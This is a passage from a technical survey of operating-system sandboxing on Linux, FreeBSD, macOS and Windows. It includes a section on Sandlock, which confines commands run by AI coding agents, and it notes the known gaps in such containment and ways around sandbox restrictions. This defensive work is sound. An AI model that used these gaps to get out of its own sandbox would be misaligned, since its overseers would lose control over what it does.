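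Delegation does not remove every race by itself, because the file system is still shared and a badly written agent could open the wrong file. But the agent's developers can use known safe procedures, whereas a filter has to deal with whatever procedure the confined program uses. The agent also has to keep its own record of the program's current directory and user identity. Duplicated records like these caused trouble in Janus, but the agent uses its records to carry out requests itself. A mistake in them could still be harmful, but it would not lead the agent to approve one request while the kernel carried out another.

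Ostia adds about 27 microseconds for each file opened, so a viewer that opened 100 files would take less than 3 milliseconds longer. Web serving, decompression and audio encoding each slowed by less than 1% on the test laptop. A software build took 24.5% longer under Ostia and 8.1% longer under J2. Garfinkel and colleagues regarded the build as a worst case because it opens so many files.

Ostia was much faster than J2 when many processes opened files at the same time. J2 took 21 seconds to open and close a million files for one process, but 376 seconds when 100 processes shared the work, because they all had to wait for a single monitor. Ostia took about 32 seconds in both cases. J2's slowdown came more from its single monitor than from filtering itself, since the original Janus had used one monitor per process.

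Ostia's builders argue for its security mostly from its design, and they did not report a trial by outside attackers. Still, its kernel module is smaller than J2's, which is an advantage because it leaves less room for bugs in the kernel. Ostia's module took a few days to write, while J2's took many weeks.

### Why the final check moved into the kernel

Janus was originally appealing because it needed no new kernel code, but both J2 and Ostia did. Systrace had also moved some of its work into the kernel. They relied on the kernel because only it can determine for certain which file or connection a request will reach at the moment the request takes effect. A monitor outside the kernel can examine the name in a request, but the user wants to protect the file or connection that the name refers to.

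In *Linux Security Modules*, Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002) described placing hooks, which are calls to a security module, throughout the Linux kernel so that the module could check the object itself. When a program opens a file, the kernel first finds the file and applies its ordinary permission checks. Just before the kernel would grant access, a hook calls the module, which decides whether this process may perform this operation on this object. The kernel has already turned the name into its own internal record of the file, so a later change to the name makes no difference. The module also doesn't need a second copy of the kernel's rules for interpreting names, which had caused many of Janus's mistakes.

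Watson recommended frameworks of this kind, including those in FreeBSD and Mac OS X. He thought wrappers were a bad idea unless someone rewrote the operating system to work by passing messages. Ostia had already done something similar for the sensitive calls.

Goldberg and colleagues objected to kernel changes because of the danger of bugs and the need for an administrator. Both objections apply again when the check moves into the kernel. The Linux design reduces the danger from bugs a little. With few exceptions, the kernel calls the module only when it was about to grant access, so a badly written policy can usually deny access but not grant more. This does not protect against a memory error in the module's own code, and an administrator still has to load the module.

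Delegation remained useful alongside these kernel checks because some requests are too complex for a short kernel rule to decide. In Chromium, for example, the operating system denies sandboxed processes direct access, and a broker performs permitted operations for them.

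## What do Linux, FreeBSD and macOS now offer for confining a process?

On Linux, FreeBSD and macOS, an ordinary program can now give up some of its own rights without the administrator privileges that chroot required in 1996. The kernel enforces the restriction from then on. FreeBSD and macOS each have one main mechanism, while Linux has several, which different people developed over two decades. Each Linux mechanism provides only part of what a sandbox needs, so a Linux sandbox usually combines them.

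### Seccomp filters system calls

The first version of seccomp appeared in Linux in 2005. A process that switched it on could do little more than exit and read and write files it already had open, and few programs can work within those limits. Linux 3.5, released in 2012, added filters, which are small programs that a process gives to the kernel. The kernel runs the filter at every system call to decide how to handle the call.

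The filter uses BPF, a simple instruction language that Linux already used to select network packets. Its input is a short record containing the system call number, the arguments and the processor architecture. Its result can make the kernel carry out the call, return an error or kill the process. If a process has installed several filters, the kernel applies the strictest result. Child processes inherit the filters, and no process can remove one.

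Any process may install a filter if it first sets a flag called no_new_privs. The flag prevents the process and its children from gaining rights by starting a Unix program that always runs as administrator. Without this requirement, a user could start such a program under a filter that stopped it from dropping its rights, a danger Garfinkel had described.

A seccomp filter cannot check file names. Suppose a program tries to open /home/ana/cat.jpg. The filter can check the system call's arguments, which are numbers. One holds flags that show whether the file is to be opened for reading or writing. Another holds the address of the file name in the program's memory, but the filter cannot read the text stored there, so it cannot allow cat.jpg and refuse tax.pdf. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* presents this limit as an advantage because it prevents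 the race that let programs evade Systrace.

The same document warns that system call numbers can differ between architectures. One machine may accept both 32-bit and 64-bit calls, so a filter that checks the number without the architecture may allow or block the wrong call. The document also states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". Filtering reduces the amount of kernel code a program can reach, and other mechanisms must control which files and connections the program may use.

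### Namespaces and bubblewrap

A Linux namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something the whole machine normally shares. Processes in a mount namespace have their own directory tree. A new network namespace has no connection to the outside. Programs in a process namespace cannot see or send signals to processes outside it.

Linux has had mount namespaces since 2002, but for years only administrators could create namespaces of any kind. In February 2013, Linux 3.8 let any user create a user namespace. A user namespace has its own list of accounts, so a process that Ana starts can be the administrator inside it while the rest of the system still treats the process as Ana's. The process can then create the other kinds of namespace for itself.

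Bubblewrap is a small tool that does this setup. Its public code repository dates from February 2016, according to Ecosyste.ms, and Flatpak, a system for distributing Linux desktop applications, relies on the tool. According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, the confined program starts with an empty directory tree held in memory. The user then adds the files and folders the program needs, making each one read-only or writable. Bubblewrap can also load a seccomp filter. By default it separates only the directory tree, so the program keeps its network access unless the user sets the option that removes it. The manual recommends giving the program its own terminal session, because otherwise it might be able to type commands into the user's terminal.

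Linux namespaces control which resources a process can see, but they only coarsely limit what it can do with those resources. For example, a program either has network access or has none, unless someone builds a virtual network with its own firewall.

### Landlock adds rules for files and ports

Linux 5.13 introduced Landlock in 2021. It uses the kernel hooks that Wright and colleagues had described in 2002, but where earlier security modules took their policy from an administrator, any process can use Landlock to restrict itself. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, sets out the procedure:

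1. The program lists the kinds of action that the kernel should deny by default, such as reading files, writing them or connecting to a TCP port. TCP is the protocol that carries most internet traffic.
2. It adds exceptions. For files, it opens a folder or a single file and passes the descriptor to the kernel along with the permitted actions. The rule attaches to the file or folder itself and not to its name.
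3. It sets no_new_privs and enforces the rules on itself.

After this the program can add restrictions but never remove any. It can stack up to 16 sets of rules, and an action must pass every set as well as the ordinary permission checks. A sandboxed program can therefore put its own helpers in a tighter sandbox. Files that the program opened before enforcing the rules stay usable.

Landlock's network rules can restrict which ports a program uses, but not which hosts it contacts. A program allowed to use port 443, the usual port for secure web traffic, can therefore contact any web server. Older kernels also lack some protections, because developers have added to Landlock in stages. Its first two versions could not stop a program from emptying a file that it had no right to write. Rules for UDP, one of the two main protocols for carrying internet traffic, arrived only in version 10, which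 the documentation for Linux 7.2 covers. Ubuntu, one of the most widely used Linux distributions, built its long-term release of April 2026 on Linux 7.0.

Salaün advises programs to check which version the kernel has and use whatever protection it offers. This is sensible for a document viewer, whose users are better off with partial protection than none. It is riskier for someone who plans to run hostile code and relies on a rule the kernel may not support.

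### An image converter under Linux

Suppose Ana wants to convert holiday.heic to holiday.png, but a malicious picture might be able to take over the converter. The converter must be able to read holiday.heic and the shared libraries in /usr, and to write holiday.png, but it must not use the network. A launcher first creates an empty holiday.png, so the converter doesn't need permission to create files. The launcher can then enforce most of this policy with either bubblewrap or Landlock, and add a seccomp filter in both cases.

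| Part of the policy | With bubblewrap | With Landlock | What remains open without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one picture | Only the picture and the libraries appear in the directory tree | Rules allow reading the picture and the libraries | The converter can read everything Ana can |
| Write one picture | holiday.png is the only writable file from the disk | A rule allows writing and emptying holiday.png | It can alter or erase Ana's other files |
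| Use no network | A new network namespace has no outside connection | No port is allowed, and seccomp refuses other kinds of network connection | It can send out whatever it reads |
| Leave other programs alone | A new process namespace hides them | Landlock blocks signals to them | It can shut down Ana's other programs |
| Use little of the kernel | Seccomp refuses calls the converter never needs | The same | A flaw in any system call may offer a way out |

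The parts of this policy depend on one another. If Ana cuts off the network but forgets to restrict what the converter can read, a hijacked converter cannot send her tax records anywhere, but it can still hide them in holiday.png, which she may later publish. The picture is one of Lampson's legitimate channels, and no file rule can close it, because the converter has to write that file.

A converter without network access could still take an indirect route of the kind Garfinkel warned about. It could reach a local service through a Unix socket, a connection point between programs on the same computer. Bubblewrap hides most of these sockets along with the rest of the disk. Landlock could not restrict the ones that appear as files until version 9. Bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp do not stop the converter from using up the memory or the processor. Linux limits the use of those with a separate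 mechanism called control groups.

### The dispute over unprivileged namespaces

Bubblewrap needs a user namespace unless an administrator runs it, and some distributions have been reluctant to let ordinary users create one. Inside a user namespace, Ana's process can mount file systems and configure networks. This gives it no extra power over the real machine as long as the kernel code for those jobs is correct, but previously only administrators could reach that code. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, argues that exposing this code would be a risk even if namespaces had no bugs, because an attacker needs only one bug in the exposed code. It cites a 2023 Google report in which 44% of the exploits required unprivileged user namespaces. Google collected the exploits through a programme that pays researchers for attacks on Linux, so the share among real break-ins may be different.

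The argument for allowing unprivileged user namespaces is that they let ordinary users build a sandbox themselves. Otherwise a helper with administrator rights has to build it, and a flaw in the helper can hand over the whole machine. Bubblewrap could long be installed as such a helper. In April 2026, *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163* (McVittie, 2026) reported that two recent versions installed this way let a local user interfere with the set-up and gain rights. Version 0.11.2 fixed the flaw. Debian (2026) called installing Bubblewrap this way a security risk that was rarely necessary. Bubblewrap's *Release 0.12.0* removed the option that August, partly because nearly all modern distributions now support unprivileged user namespaces to some extent.

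Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 and Debian 8 did not let ordinary users create user namespaces, according to Bubblewrap. Debian has now allowed it by default for several years. An administrator can still set the permitted number of user namespaces to zero, but bubblewrap then stops working, according to Debian.

Since version 24.04, Ubuntu has by default restricted user namespaces without disabling them. It does this with AppArmor, a kernel security module that applies profiles to individual programs. A program without a suitable profile can create a user namespace but gets no administrator rights inside it. Profiles exempt Chrome and other applications that build their own sandboxes. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* explains that disabling user namespaces for everyone would break desktop environments, Flatpak and container tools.

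Researchers at Qualys, a security company, found three ways around the restriction. One works because some exempt programs can run any other command, which then shares the exemption. Ubuntu replied that these were limitations and not vulnerabilities, since a bypass gives an attacker only what most distributions allow anyway. It recommended narrower profiles and a setting that stops a program from switching to a more permissive profile. Ubuntu 26.04 adopted the stricter setting. A participant in the forum thread *Issues in Ubuntu 26.04* objected that it breaks almost all container managers of a common type, and that Canonical's own container manager turns it off at startup.

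AppArmor is also kernel code, and it can have bugs. In 2026 Qualys found nine vulnerabilities in it, and Ubuntu's *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available* lists gaining full administrator rights among the possible effects. Goldberg and colleagues had worried about this risk in 1996.

Much of the dispute concerns programs that are not in a sandbox. Bubblewrap has an option to stop the confined program from creating more user namespaces once the sandbox is built, so the converter need not have access to the extra kernel code. Every unconfined program on the machine still has that access, unless something like Ubuntu's profiles restricts it. Landlock and seccomp avoid the problem because neither needs a user namespace.

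### Sandlock keeps a supervisor for the remaining decisions

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, May 2026) uses those two mechanisms to sandbox the commands that AI coding agents run on a developer's own computer. Each sandbox has to start quickly, because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and it has to work without administrator rights, which developers often lack.

Some rules are known before a command starts, such as which folder it may change. Sandlock compiles these into Landlock rules and a seccomp filter, which the kernel enforces on its own. Other decisions depend on what the command does, such as which server it tries to contact. For those, Sandlock uses a seccomp feature that pauses a system call and notifies another process, the supervisor.

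This brings back the outside monitor of Janus and Systrace, but only for selected calls and with precautions against the old races. When a command tries to connect to a server, the supervisor checks its own copy of the address and makes the connection itself, as Ostia's agents did, using a duplicate of the command's network socket. Sandlock looks up the permitted host names once, at startup, so a later change in DNS records cannot redirect a connection.

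Landlock still controls which paths a command may use. The developer's software can also inspect a new program's arguments before it starts. The kernel reads those arguments again after the inspection, so Sandlock first freezes every thread and process that could alter them. If it can't freeze them all, it blocks the program from starting. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on this inspection to block particular tools, since hostile code can rename them. They suggest using it to detect when the work enters a new phase, for example to cut off the network once a package has finished installing and its tests begin.

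They measured Sandlock on a computer with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. To measure startup time, they took the median of 20 runs of the trivial command echo after a warm-up. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds, for a total of about 6. Docker, a widely used container system, took roughly 44 times as long. At that rate, an agent's 60 commands would take about a third of a second to start under Sandlock and about 16 seconds under Docker.

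Wang and Zheng also tested the Redis database with 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients, and repeated the test five times. Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within normal variation. The test used the default fixed rules, so it mostly measures performance when the supervisor has little to do. When the supervisor had to handle every message, a small exchange between two programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20. That would slow a busy local service considerably, but it would matter little to a program waiting for a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second to answer a request.

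There is less evidence about security. Sandlock passed all ten checks of whether it allowed and refused the right actions, but none involved an attacker trying to break out. It does not cover kernel flaws, side channels or deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources. Its memory limit counts what a program requests, which is enough to contain a buggy program but not a determined attacker. It can apply rules to individual pages on encrypted websites only if the confined program trusts a special certificate. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later and refuses to run on older versions, whereas Salaün's advice would allow it to run there with a weaker policy. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine when one computer runs hostile code from many customers.

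### Capsicum removes names altogether

Wang and Zheng call Capsicum the closest ancestor of their sandbox. Robert Watson, who had demonstrated the races in Systrace, presented Capsicum with three colleagues in 2010. FreeBSD included it as an experimental feature in version 9.0, in 2012, and has enabled it by default since version 10.0, in 2014.

Capsicum avoids the problems that names caused for Janus and its successors. In its capability mode, a process can no longer use system-wide names, including ordinary file paths, network addresses and the IDs of other processes. It can use only the descriptors it already holds and any that another process passes to it. Each descriptor can also carry a list of permitted operations, which the process can shorten but not extend. A process with a descriptor for a folder can open files inside that folder but not outside it.

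Any process can enter capability mode with a single system call, but it can never leave. Ana's converter would open both pictures, limit one descriptor to reading and the other to writing, and enter capability mode before reading any of the picture. It needs no policy file, and it no longer depends on a file name that someone could change.

The drawback is that developers have to write the program this way. Most existing programs open files such as fonts or settings while they run, and those attempts fail in capability mode. Capsicum also cannot express a rule such as "connect only to this website", so the program needs a helper outside the sandbox to make the connection and pass it in. FreeBSD provides a set of such helpers, called Casper, for common jobs like looking up internet addresses. Capsicum therefore suits programs whose developers are willing to reorganise them, whereas bubblewrap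 can confine an unmodified program.

### Seatbelt and Apple's retreat from sandbox-exec

Apple added its sandbox, known as Seatbelt, to Mac OS X 10.5 in 2007. The kernel checks a process's operations against a profile, a written list of what is permitted and forbidden. For example, a profile can forbid all network access and all writing, then permit writing inside one folder. Later rules override earlier ones, much as in Janus. One profile covers files, network and communication with other programs, so Ana's converter would not need a second mechanism.

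On macOS, a program can apply a profile to itself with the function sandbox_init, and any user can start an unmodified program under a profile with the command sandbox-exec. Child processes inherit the restrictions, and files already open stay usable, according to Apple's manual page *SANDBOX(7)* (2010). In *Restricting child process sandbox*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, a developer reported that a child process could not add its own sandbox if its parent already had one. Landlock's stacked rules allow a child to add its own restrictions to those of its parent.

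Apple's manual page *SANDBOX-EXEC(1)* marks `sandbox-exec` as deprecated and directs developers to App Sandbox instead. Under App Sandbox, an application declares in advance which resources it needs and keeps its files in its own folder. *Sandboxing on macOS* notes that Apple requires this for other companies' applications in the Mac App Store, but that many large applications sold elsewhere use custom profiles because App Sandbox is too inflexible. App Sandbox suits command-line tools even less. In *Crashing in sandbox-exec (FB16964888)*, a developer who wanted to sandbox software builds told Apple that App Sandbox did not apply, "because we aren't an app".

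Apple does not officially support custom profiles. An Apple engineer wrote in the forum discussion that the company has never publicly documented the profile format, although some people use it. They have to work out the rules themselves, and Apple could change them without notice.

In 2026 Apple went further and began removing its ready-made profiles, which a program could request by name. Janiyan (2026), in *sandbox-darwin.c*, found that OpenSSH, the standard program for secure remote login, no longer compiled with Apple's newest development kit because one of these profiles was missing. It compiled once Janiyan turned off its sandbox. According to the new manual, macOS would kill any process that was built with the kit for macOS 27 or later and tried to use one of these profiles. Schwarze (2026), in *sandbox-darwin.c*, removed the sandbox code from mandoc, the program that displays manual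 pages on macOS, and knew of no replacement that free software could use.

That warning concerns the ready-made profiles and does not mention custom ones. Gas Town's *macOS sandbox-exec Research Report* (2026) found in March that sandbox-exec still worked on macOS 15, and noted that Apple's own services depend on the same kernel mechanism. That finding predates macOS 27, which Apple released in September. Developers of new tools have kept choosing Seatbelt despite the deprecation. For instance, Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) found that OpenAI's coding agent Codex used Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock with seccomp on Linux.

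## What does Windows offer for restricting a process?

Windows restricts programs mainly through the check it already makes whenever a program opens a file. This check uses the process's access token, a record of its identity and rights, and two programs that Ana starts can have different tokens. On Linux the ordinary check depends on the user's account, so mechanisms such as Landlock had to add further checks for programs that share an account. Microsoft's *Restricted Tokens* explains that an ordinary program can start another with a weakened copy of its own token, so this kind of sandbox needs no administrator rights.

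### The access check

Windows identifies users, groups and other holders of rights by labels called security identifiers, or SIDs. A token contains the user's SID, the SIDs of her groups and one for the current logon session. It also lists privileges, which are special powers such as taking ownership of other people's files.

Files, processes and many other objects have an access control list, or ACL. Each entry in the list allows or denies certain rights to one SID. Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works* describes how the kernel compares the token with the list:

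1. The program asks to open an object with particular rights, for example to read and write it.
2. The kernel goes through the list from the top and skips every entry whose SID is not in the token.
3. If an entry allows some of the requested rights, the kernel crosses them off the request.
4. If an entry denies a right that is still outstanding, the kernel refuses the whole request.
5. Once no rights are outstanding, the kernel grants access. If the list ends first, it refuses.

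A successful program receives a handle, the Windows counterpart of a Unix descriptor, and can go on using it without another check.

The order of the entries matters. Suppose a file's first entry allows Ana to read it, and the second denies her group, Staff, both reading and writing. If a program running as Ana asks only to read, the kernel grants the request at the first entry and never reaches the second. If it asks to read and write, the second entry denies writing, and the kernel refuses the whole request.

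Windows lets everyone use an object that has no access control list, but denies access if the list exists and is empty. The owner can normally read and change the list even when it is empty, according to Microsoft's *Access Check Algorithm Pseudocode*. An unrestricted program running as Ana can therefore give itself access to almost any file she owns.

### Deny-only groups and restricted tokens

A developer can weaken a token by marking some of its SIDs as deny-only. The kernel then ignores entries that allow access to those SIDs but still applies entries that deny it. Deleting a group from the token would be riskier, because a contractor's program could then open a file whose list denies access to the contractors group. According to Microsoft's *SID Attributes in an Access Token*, nobody can remove the deny-only mark.

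Since Vista, Windows has used deny-only groups to limit the programs that administrators run. When an administrator logs on, Windows creates two tokens. Nearly all programs get the one in which the Administrators group is deny-only. The other is for tasks the administrator explicitly approves.

Deny-only groups alone do little to contain a hijacked document viewer, because Ana's own SID is still enabled. *Practical Windows Sandboxing Part 1*, by a Microsoft engineer, calls such a sandbox a "speed bump". The viewer can still edit Ana's files or get its rights back through one of her unrestricted programs.

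A restricted token can close this gap with a second list of SIDs, called restricting SIDs. The kernel runs the access check once with the token's enabled SIDs and once with the restricting SIDs, and grants access only if both checks allow it. Suppose a folder's ACL gives Ana full control and the built-in SID RESTRICTED read access. If the viewer's second list contains RESTRICTED but not Ana, the first check allows everything and the second allows only reading, so the viewer can only read.

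Microsoft's *CreateRestrictedToken function (securitybaseapi.h)* also describes a write-restricted token, for which Windows applies the second check only to writing. This suits a program that needs to read most of what Ana can read but should change very little, though it does not keep her documents private.

Restricted tokens are awkward to use. The function that creates them takes a list of groups to disable, but the engineer thought it should take a list of groups to keep, because any group the developer forgets to disable stays enabled. Saltzer and Schroeder had made the same argument for refusing access by default. Privileges pose a similar problem because a new version of Windows may add some that the developer doesn't know about, although a single setting now removes all but one.

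A program started with a restricted token may also fail almost immediately with an obscure error. Windows gives each new process an ACL, and the default ACL may not grant access to the restricted token, which leaves the process unable to access itself. The engineer fixed this by adding the logon session's SID to the default ACL.

Restricted tokens date from Windows 2000, as part of a sandboxing project called SAFER. The engineer considered SAFER something of a failure because it tried to confine general-purpose programs on the same desktop as everything else. Restricted tokens later worked better in MOICE, an Office document converter that Microsoft built with the restrictions in mind.

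### Integrity levels

Windows Vista added integrity levels in 2007. Each process has a level that indicates how trusted it is: untrusted, low, medium, high or system. Most programs run at medium. Objects have levels too, and the kernel treats any object without a label as medium.

According to Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design*, the kernel compares the process's integrity level with the object's before it checks the ACL. By default, a process cannot write to an object above its own level, even if the ACL gives Ana full control. A low-integrity viewer therefore cannot change her ordinary files. It can save its own data in a folder called LocalLow, which has a low label. Windows also gives a low label to anything the viewer creates, so that the viewer can open it again later.

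The default rule blocks writing but not reading because Microsoft designed it to prevent tampering. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* describes the main threat as downloaded code that changes the user's data or takes control of other programs. Windows programs often share information, for instance through copy and paste, and a strict barrier to reading would have broken many of them. The mechanism also supports a rule against reading, but that rule protects a file only if someone sets it.

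Internet Explorer's Protected Mode, introduced with Vista, displayed web pages in a low-integrity process, while a medium-integrity broker handled tasks such as saving a file. Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* explains that the low-integrity process was still allowed to read Ana's files, partly so that she could upload pictures to websites. The process could also connect to other network services under her identity. A hijacked browser could therefore read her tax return and send it to an attacker, although it could not overwrite the file. Protected Mode thus served the first aim of sandboxing, protecting the computer, but did little for the second, protecting private data.

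By default, Windows stops a process from reading the memory of a process at a higher integrity level, because that memory may contain passwords or encryption keys.

A process also keeps its integrity level when it opens untrusted data. If Ana opens a hostile document in a medium-integrity viewer, the viewer stays at medium. Some earlier designs lowered a process's level when it read untrusted data. Microsoft rejected that approach because the process might already hold handles to more trusted objects, and closing them all could break the program. Developers therefore have to decide beforehand which programs should run at low integrity. Microsoft stated that the mechanism was "not intended as an application sandbox", although developers could use it as part of one.

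### AppContainer and its stricter form

Microsoft introduced AppContainer with Windows 8 in 2012. On his blog, Tyranid's Lair (2018), the security researcher James Forshaw welcomed it as a more consistent replacement for restricted tokens, which he found hard to reason about. A program in an AppContainer gets its own security identifier (SID) and a list of capabilities, such as internet access. Windows 8 had only a few capabilities, but Windows 10 let applications define new ones.

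According to Microsoft's *Implementing an AppContainer*, an ordinary ACL denies access to an AppContainer process by default, even if it gives Ana full control. To let the process in, the ACL must also name the container's SID, one of its capabilities or ALL APPLICATION PACKAGES, a group that includes every AppContainer. Ana's own account needs access as well, so a container cannot give a program more rights than she has.

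*Fun with AppContainers* (Scorpio Software, 2019) ran Notepad in an AppContainer and found that it could not open the user's documents until their ACLs named the container's SID. Reading failed because a process in an AppContainer can open a file only if the file's ACL grants the container access. The article attributes the failure to Notepad's low integrity level, but that alone would have blocked only writing.

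Capabilities also cover things that file permissions do not. Microsoft's *AppContainer isolation* lists the camera, microphone and location sensor among the devices blocked by default. A program needs separate permissions to use the internet, use the local network and act as a server. The internet capability can't be restricted to particular hosts, so a developer who wants to limit a program to a few needs something else, such as a firewall rule for the container's SID. Microsoft Execution Containers, a newer tool for confining AI agents, builds on AppContainer, according to an analysis by Origin.

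AppContainer also separates sandboxes from one another. MalwareTech's *Advanced Desktop Application Sandboxing via AppContainer* (2015) pointed out that low-integrity processes could interfere with each other, so malware in one sandbox could reach the browser's processes in another. A process in an AppContainer can see only the processes in its own container. According to Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control*, Windows prevents low-integrity processes outside the container from accessing it.

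The wildcard group, ALL APPLICATION PACKAGES, makes ordinary AppContainers more permissive than they may seem. Microsoft gave it access to many system files and registry keys (entries in the Windows database of settings) because many Windows functions depend on them. The Less Privileged AppContainer (LPAC), added to Windows 10 in 2017, ignores that group. To open a file or key, an LPAC process needs the access list of that file or key to include its own SID, one of its capabilities, or another group called ALL RESTRICTED APPLICATION PACKAGES.

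LPAC requires more preparation. *Sandbox*, the design document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, explains that every file the process will use, including the program's own files, must have a suitable ACL, which the installer usually sets up. Reading the registry requires the registryRead capability.

### One document, six tokens

Suppose Ana has a document called thesis.docx. Its ACL gives full control to Ana, the Administrators group and the system. The document has no integrity label, so the kernel treats it as medium integrity. The table shows what happens when programs with different tokens try to open it directly.

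| Token | Read | Write | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium integrity | allowed | allowed | Ana's entry allows both |
| Administrators group deny-only | allowed | allowed | Ana's own entry still applies |
| Write-restricted | allowed | refused | The second check covers only writing, and the ACL names none of the restricting SIDs |
| Low integrity | allowed | refused | The document's level is higher, so the ACL makes no difference to writing |
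| Fully restricted | refused | refused | Ana's SID is deny-only, and the only restricting SID stands for nobody |
| AppContainer, ordinary or less privileged | refused | refused | The ACL names neither the container, its capabilities nor a group of containers |

The write-restricted and low-integrity tokens give the same result here, but they would differ in a folder whose ACL lets the group Everyone write. A write-restricted program could write there if its restricting SIDs included Everyone, but a low-integrity program could do so only if the folder also had a low label.

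If Ana wants a program in an AppContainer to read the thesis, she can add an entry that gives the container's SID the right to read it. Programs in other containers still cannot open it. If she gives that right to ALL APPLICATION PACKAGES instead, every program she runs in an ordinary AppContainer can read the thesis, but a program in an LPAC still cannot.

A more privileged process has to open the document for a fully restricted program and pass it a handle, much as Ostia's agents passed descriptors. The program can then use that document without gaining any rights to the folder that contains it. Chromium uses a fully restricted token for the processes that interpret web pages. But the developer has to arrange in advance for almost everything such a process needs, whereas a low-integrity program can open most files itself.

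### What the access check leaves out

The check cannot protect an object that has no ACL. The older FAT and FAT32 disk formats, which are common on memory sticks, do not store ACLs. Chromium warns that even its strictest token does not protect files on a disk in these formats from a malicious program that can work out their names.

Another gap is the messages that programs send to control on-screen windows, for example to change the text in a box. Traditionally, any program could send these messages to any other program on the same desktop, and Windows did not check the sender's permissions. A restricted viewer might therefore have been able to make an unrestricted program act for it. Janus faced much the same problem with the X server.

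Vista closed part of this gap by comparing integrity levels. A low-integrity program can no longer send a medium-integrity window most messages that would change it, but it can generally still send messages that read from it, such as a request for its text. According to Microsoft, programs at all levels still share the clipboard, and a low-integrity program can paint over another program's window. This could mislead Ana about what she is looking at.

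Microsoft therefore tells developers to run programs that have restricted tokens on a separate desktop. A desktop here is a kernel object that holds a group of windows, and messages cannot pass from one desktop to another. Windows uses a separate one for the logon screen. An extra desktop takes about 4 MB of memory, by Chromium's estimate. It serves much the same purpose as Xnest did for Janus, but Chromium's extra desktop is never visible. A program there cannot show Ana a window, so another process has to draw the page for it.

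Job objects can restrict the use of other things that have no ACL. A job is a group of processes that Windows places under the same limits. It can stop them from using the clipboard, changing system-wide settings such as the mouse buttons, or using windows that belong to programs outside the job. It can also limit the number of processes and their use of memory and processor time, which restricted tokens do not control. Chromium's developers note that programs can break out of some job limits, so they also use a newer setting that prevents a process from starting others.

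That setting is one of several process mitigation policies, which a developer can turn on for a single process. The most important for shrinking the attack surface makes the kernel reject all calls to win32k, the kernel component that manages windows and graphics. A process that only decodes pictures or runs scripts doesn't need to create windows itself, so it can run without these calls, and a flaw in win32k becomes much harder to reach from inside the sandbox.

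Blocking win32k is cruder than seccomp, which lets a Linux program refuse individual system calls. It removes one large group of calls, but the process can still make many others. According to the Chromium project, Windows offers no practical way to stop sandboxed code from calling the kernel's services in general.

Other policies make it harder for an attacker to run new code after taking over a process. Code Integrity Guard lets the process load only properly signed libraries, which also keeps out those that antivirus and other products sometimes insert into running programs. Arbitrary Code Guard prevents the process from creating new machine code or altering its existing code. Script engines that compile programs while they run can't work under this policy, so Chromium enables the policy only for processes that don't need such compilation. Neither policy limits which files a hijacked process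 can open, so they only supplement the token.

### Isolation for ordinary desktop programs

Enhanced Protected Mode moved Internet Explorer from low integrity to AppContainer. Browser add-ons ran in the same container as web pages. Microsoft's *Granting resource access to AppContainers* therefore warned developers that any file they made accessible to an add-on would also be accessible to a hostile page.

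Applications written for Windows 8's app store ran in AppContainers, but most traditional desktop programs, known as Win32 programs, still ran with all of their user's rights. In June 2023 Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2023) introduced Win32 app isolation, which puts such programs into an AppContainer. The developer has to package the program in the MSIX format and list the capabilities it needs.

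The Application Capability Profiler helps write this list. It runs the program in a learning mode, which allows requests that isolation would refuse and records the missing capabilities. Systrace built its policies similarly, and the same cautions about training runs apply.

When Ana picks a file in the "open" dialog, Windows treats her choice as permission, and a file broker gives the program access to that file. Microsoft wanted to avoid asking users about registry keys and program files, because few people can judge such requests and a hijacked program could exploit their confusion. For some of these keys and files, Windows gives the program a private copy to change, so the program keeps working and the original stays intact. Garfinkel had recommended private copies for the same reason.

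Microsoft designed Win32 app isolation to become the default standard on Windows computers, but so far developers have had to opt in. Microsoft still included it in its guide to Windows security in May 2026, with instructions for packaging a program. App isolation can contain a well-meant program that an attacker takes over, but it offers little protection from a program that is hostile from the beginning, because the attacker would not package it that way. Microsoft offers Windows Sandbox, which uses a virtual machine, for hostile programs. Users of recent Windows 11 versions can see which programs run in an AppContainer by adding a column to Task Manager (Brink, *See Which Apps are Running in an AppContainer in Windows 11*).

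### The boundaries Microsoft promises to repair

Microsoft publishes its criteria for deciding whether a flaw in Windows deserves a security update, which it calls "servicing". It last revised the criteria in May 2026. A flaw normally has to defeat a security boundary or a security feature that Microsoft intends to maintain, and it has to be severe enough.

| Mechanism | Status in Microsoft's criteria |
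|---|---|
| AppContainer | Security boundary, serviced |
| Separation between processes, between users, and between ordinary programs and the kernel | Security boundaries, serviced |
| Access control for files and other resources | Security feature, serviced |
| Arbitrary Code Guard, Code Integrity Guard, the ban on starting child processes | Extra layers of defence, not serviced by default |
| Restricted tokens, integrity levels, job objects, separate desktops, win32k blocking | Not named |

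Under the criteria, a component counts as a boundary only if it is on the list. Low integrity is not, so a developer who relies on it alone cannot assume that Microsoft will fix every way around it. LPAC is not listed separately either, but the list's wording covers any sandbox based on AppContainer.

Microsoft may still repair flaws that affect the unnamed mechanisms. A mistake in the access check that let a restricted program open a forbidden file would defeat access control, which Microsoft does service. A flaw that let a low-integrity program take over the kernel would cross the kernel boundary. But the design allows a program to pass data between integrity levels through the clipboard.

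None of this helps much if the program starts with administrator rights. Microsoft does not treat the separation between an administrator and the kernel as a security boundary, because administrators can already turn off security features and remove updates.

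## How does Chromium contain the code that handles web pages?

Goldberg and colleagues cut document viewers off from the network, but they could not do the same to the browser, so they left it unconfined. Chromium addresses this problem by dividing the browser into processes with different rights. The browser process acts for the user, so it can reach files, the network and the screen. Renderer processes interpret web pages and run their scripts, and they can do very little else without the browser process's help.

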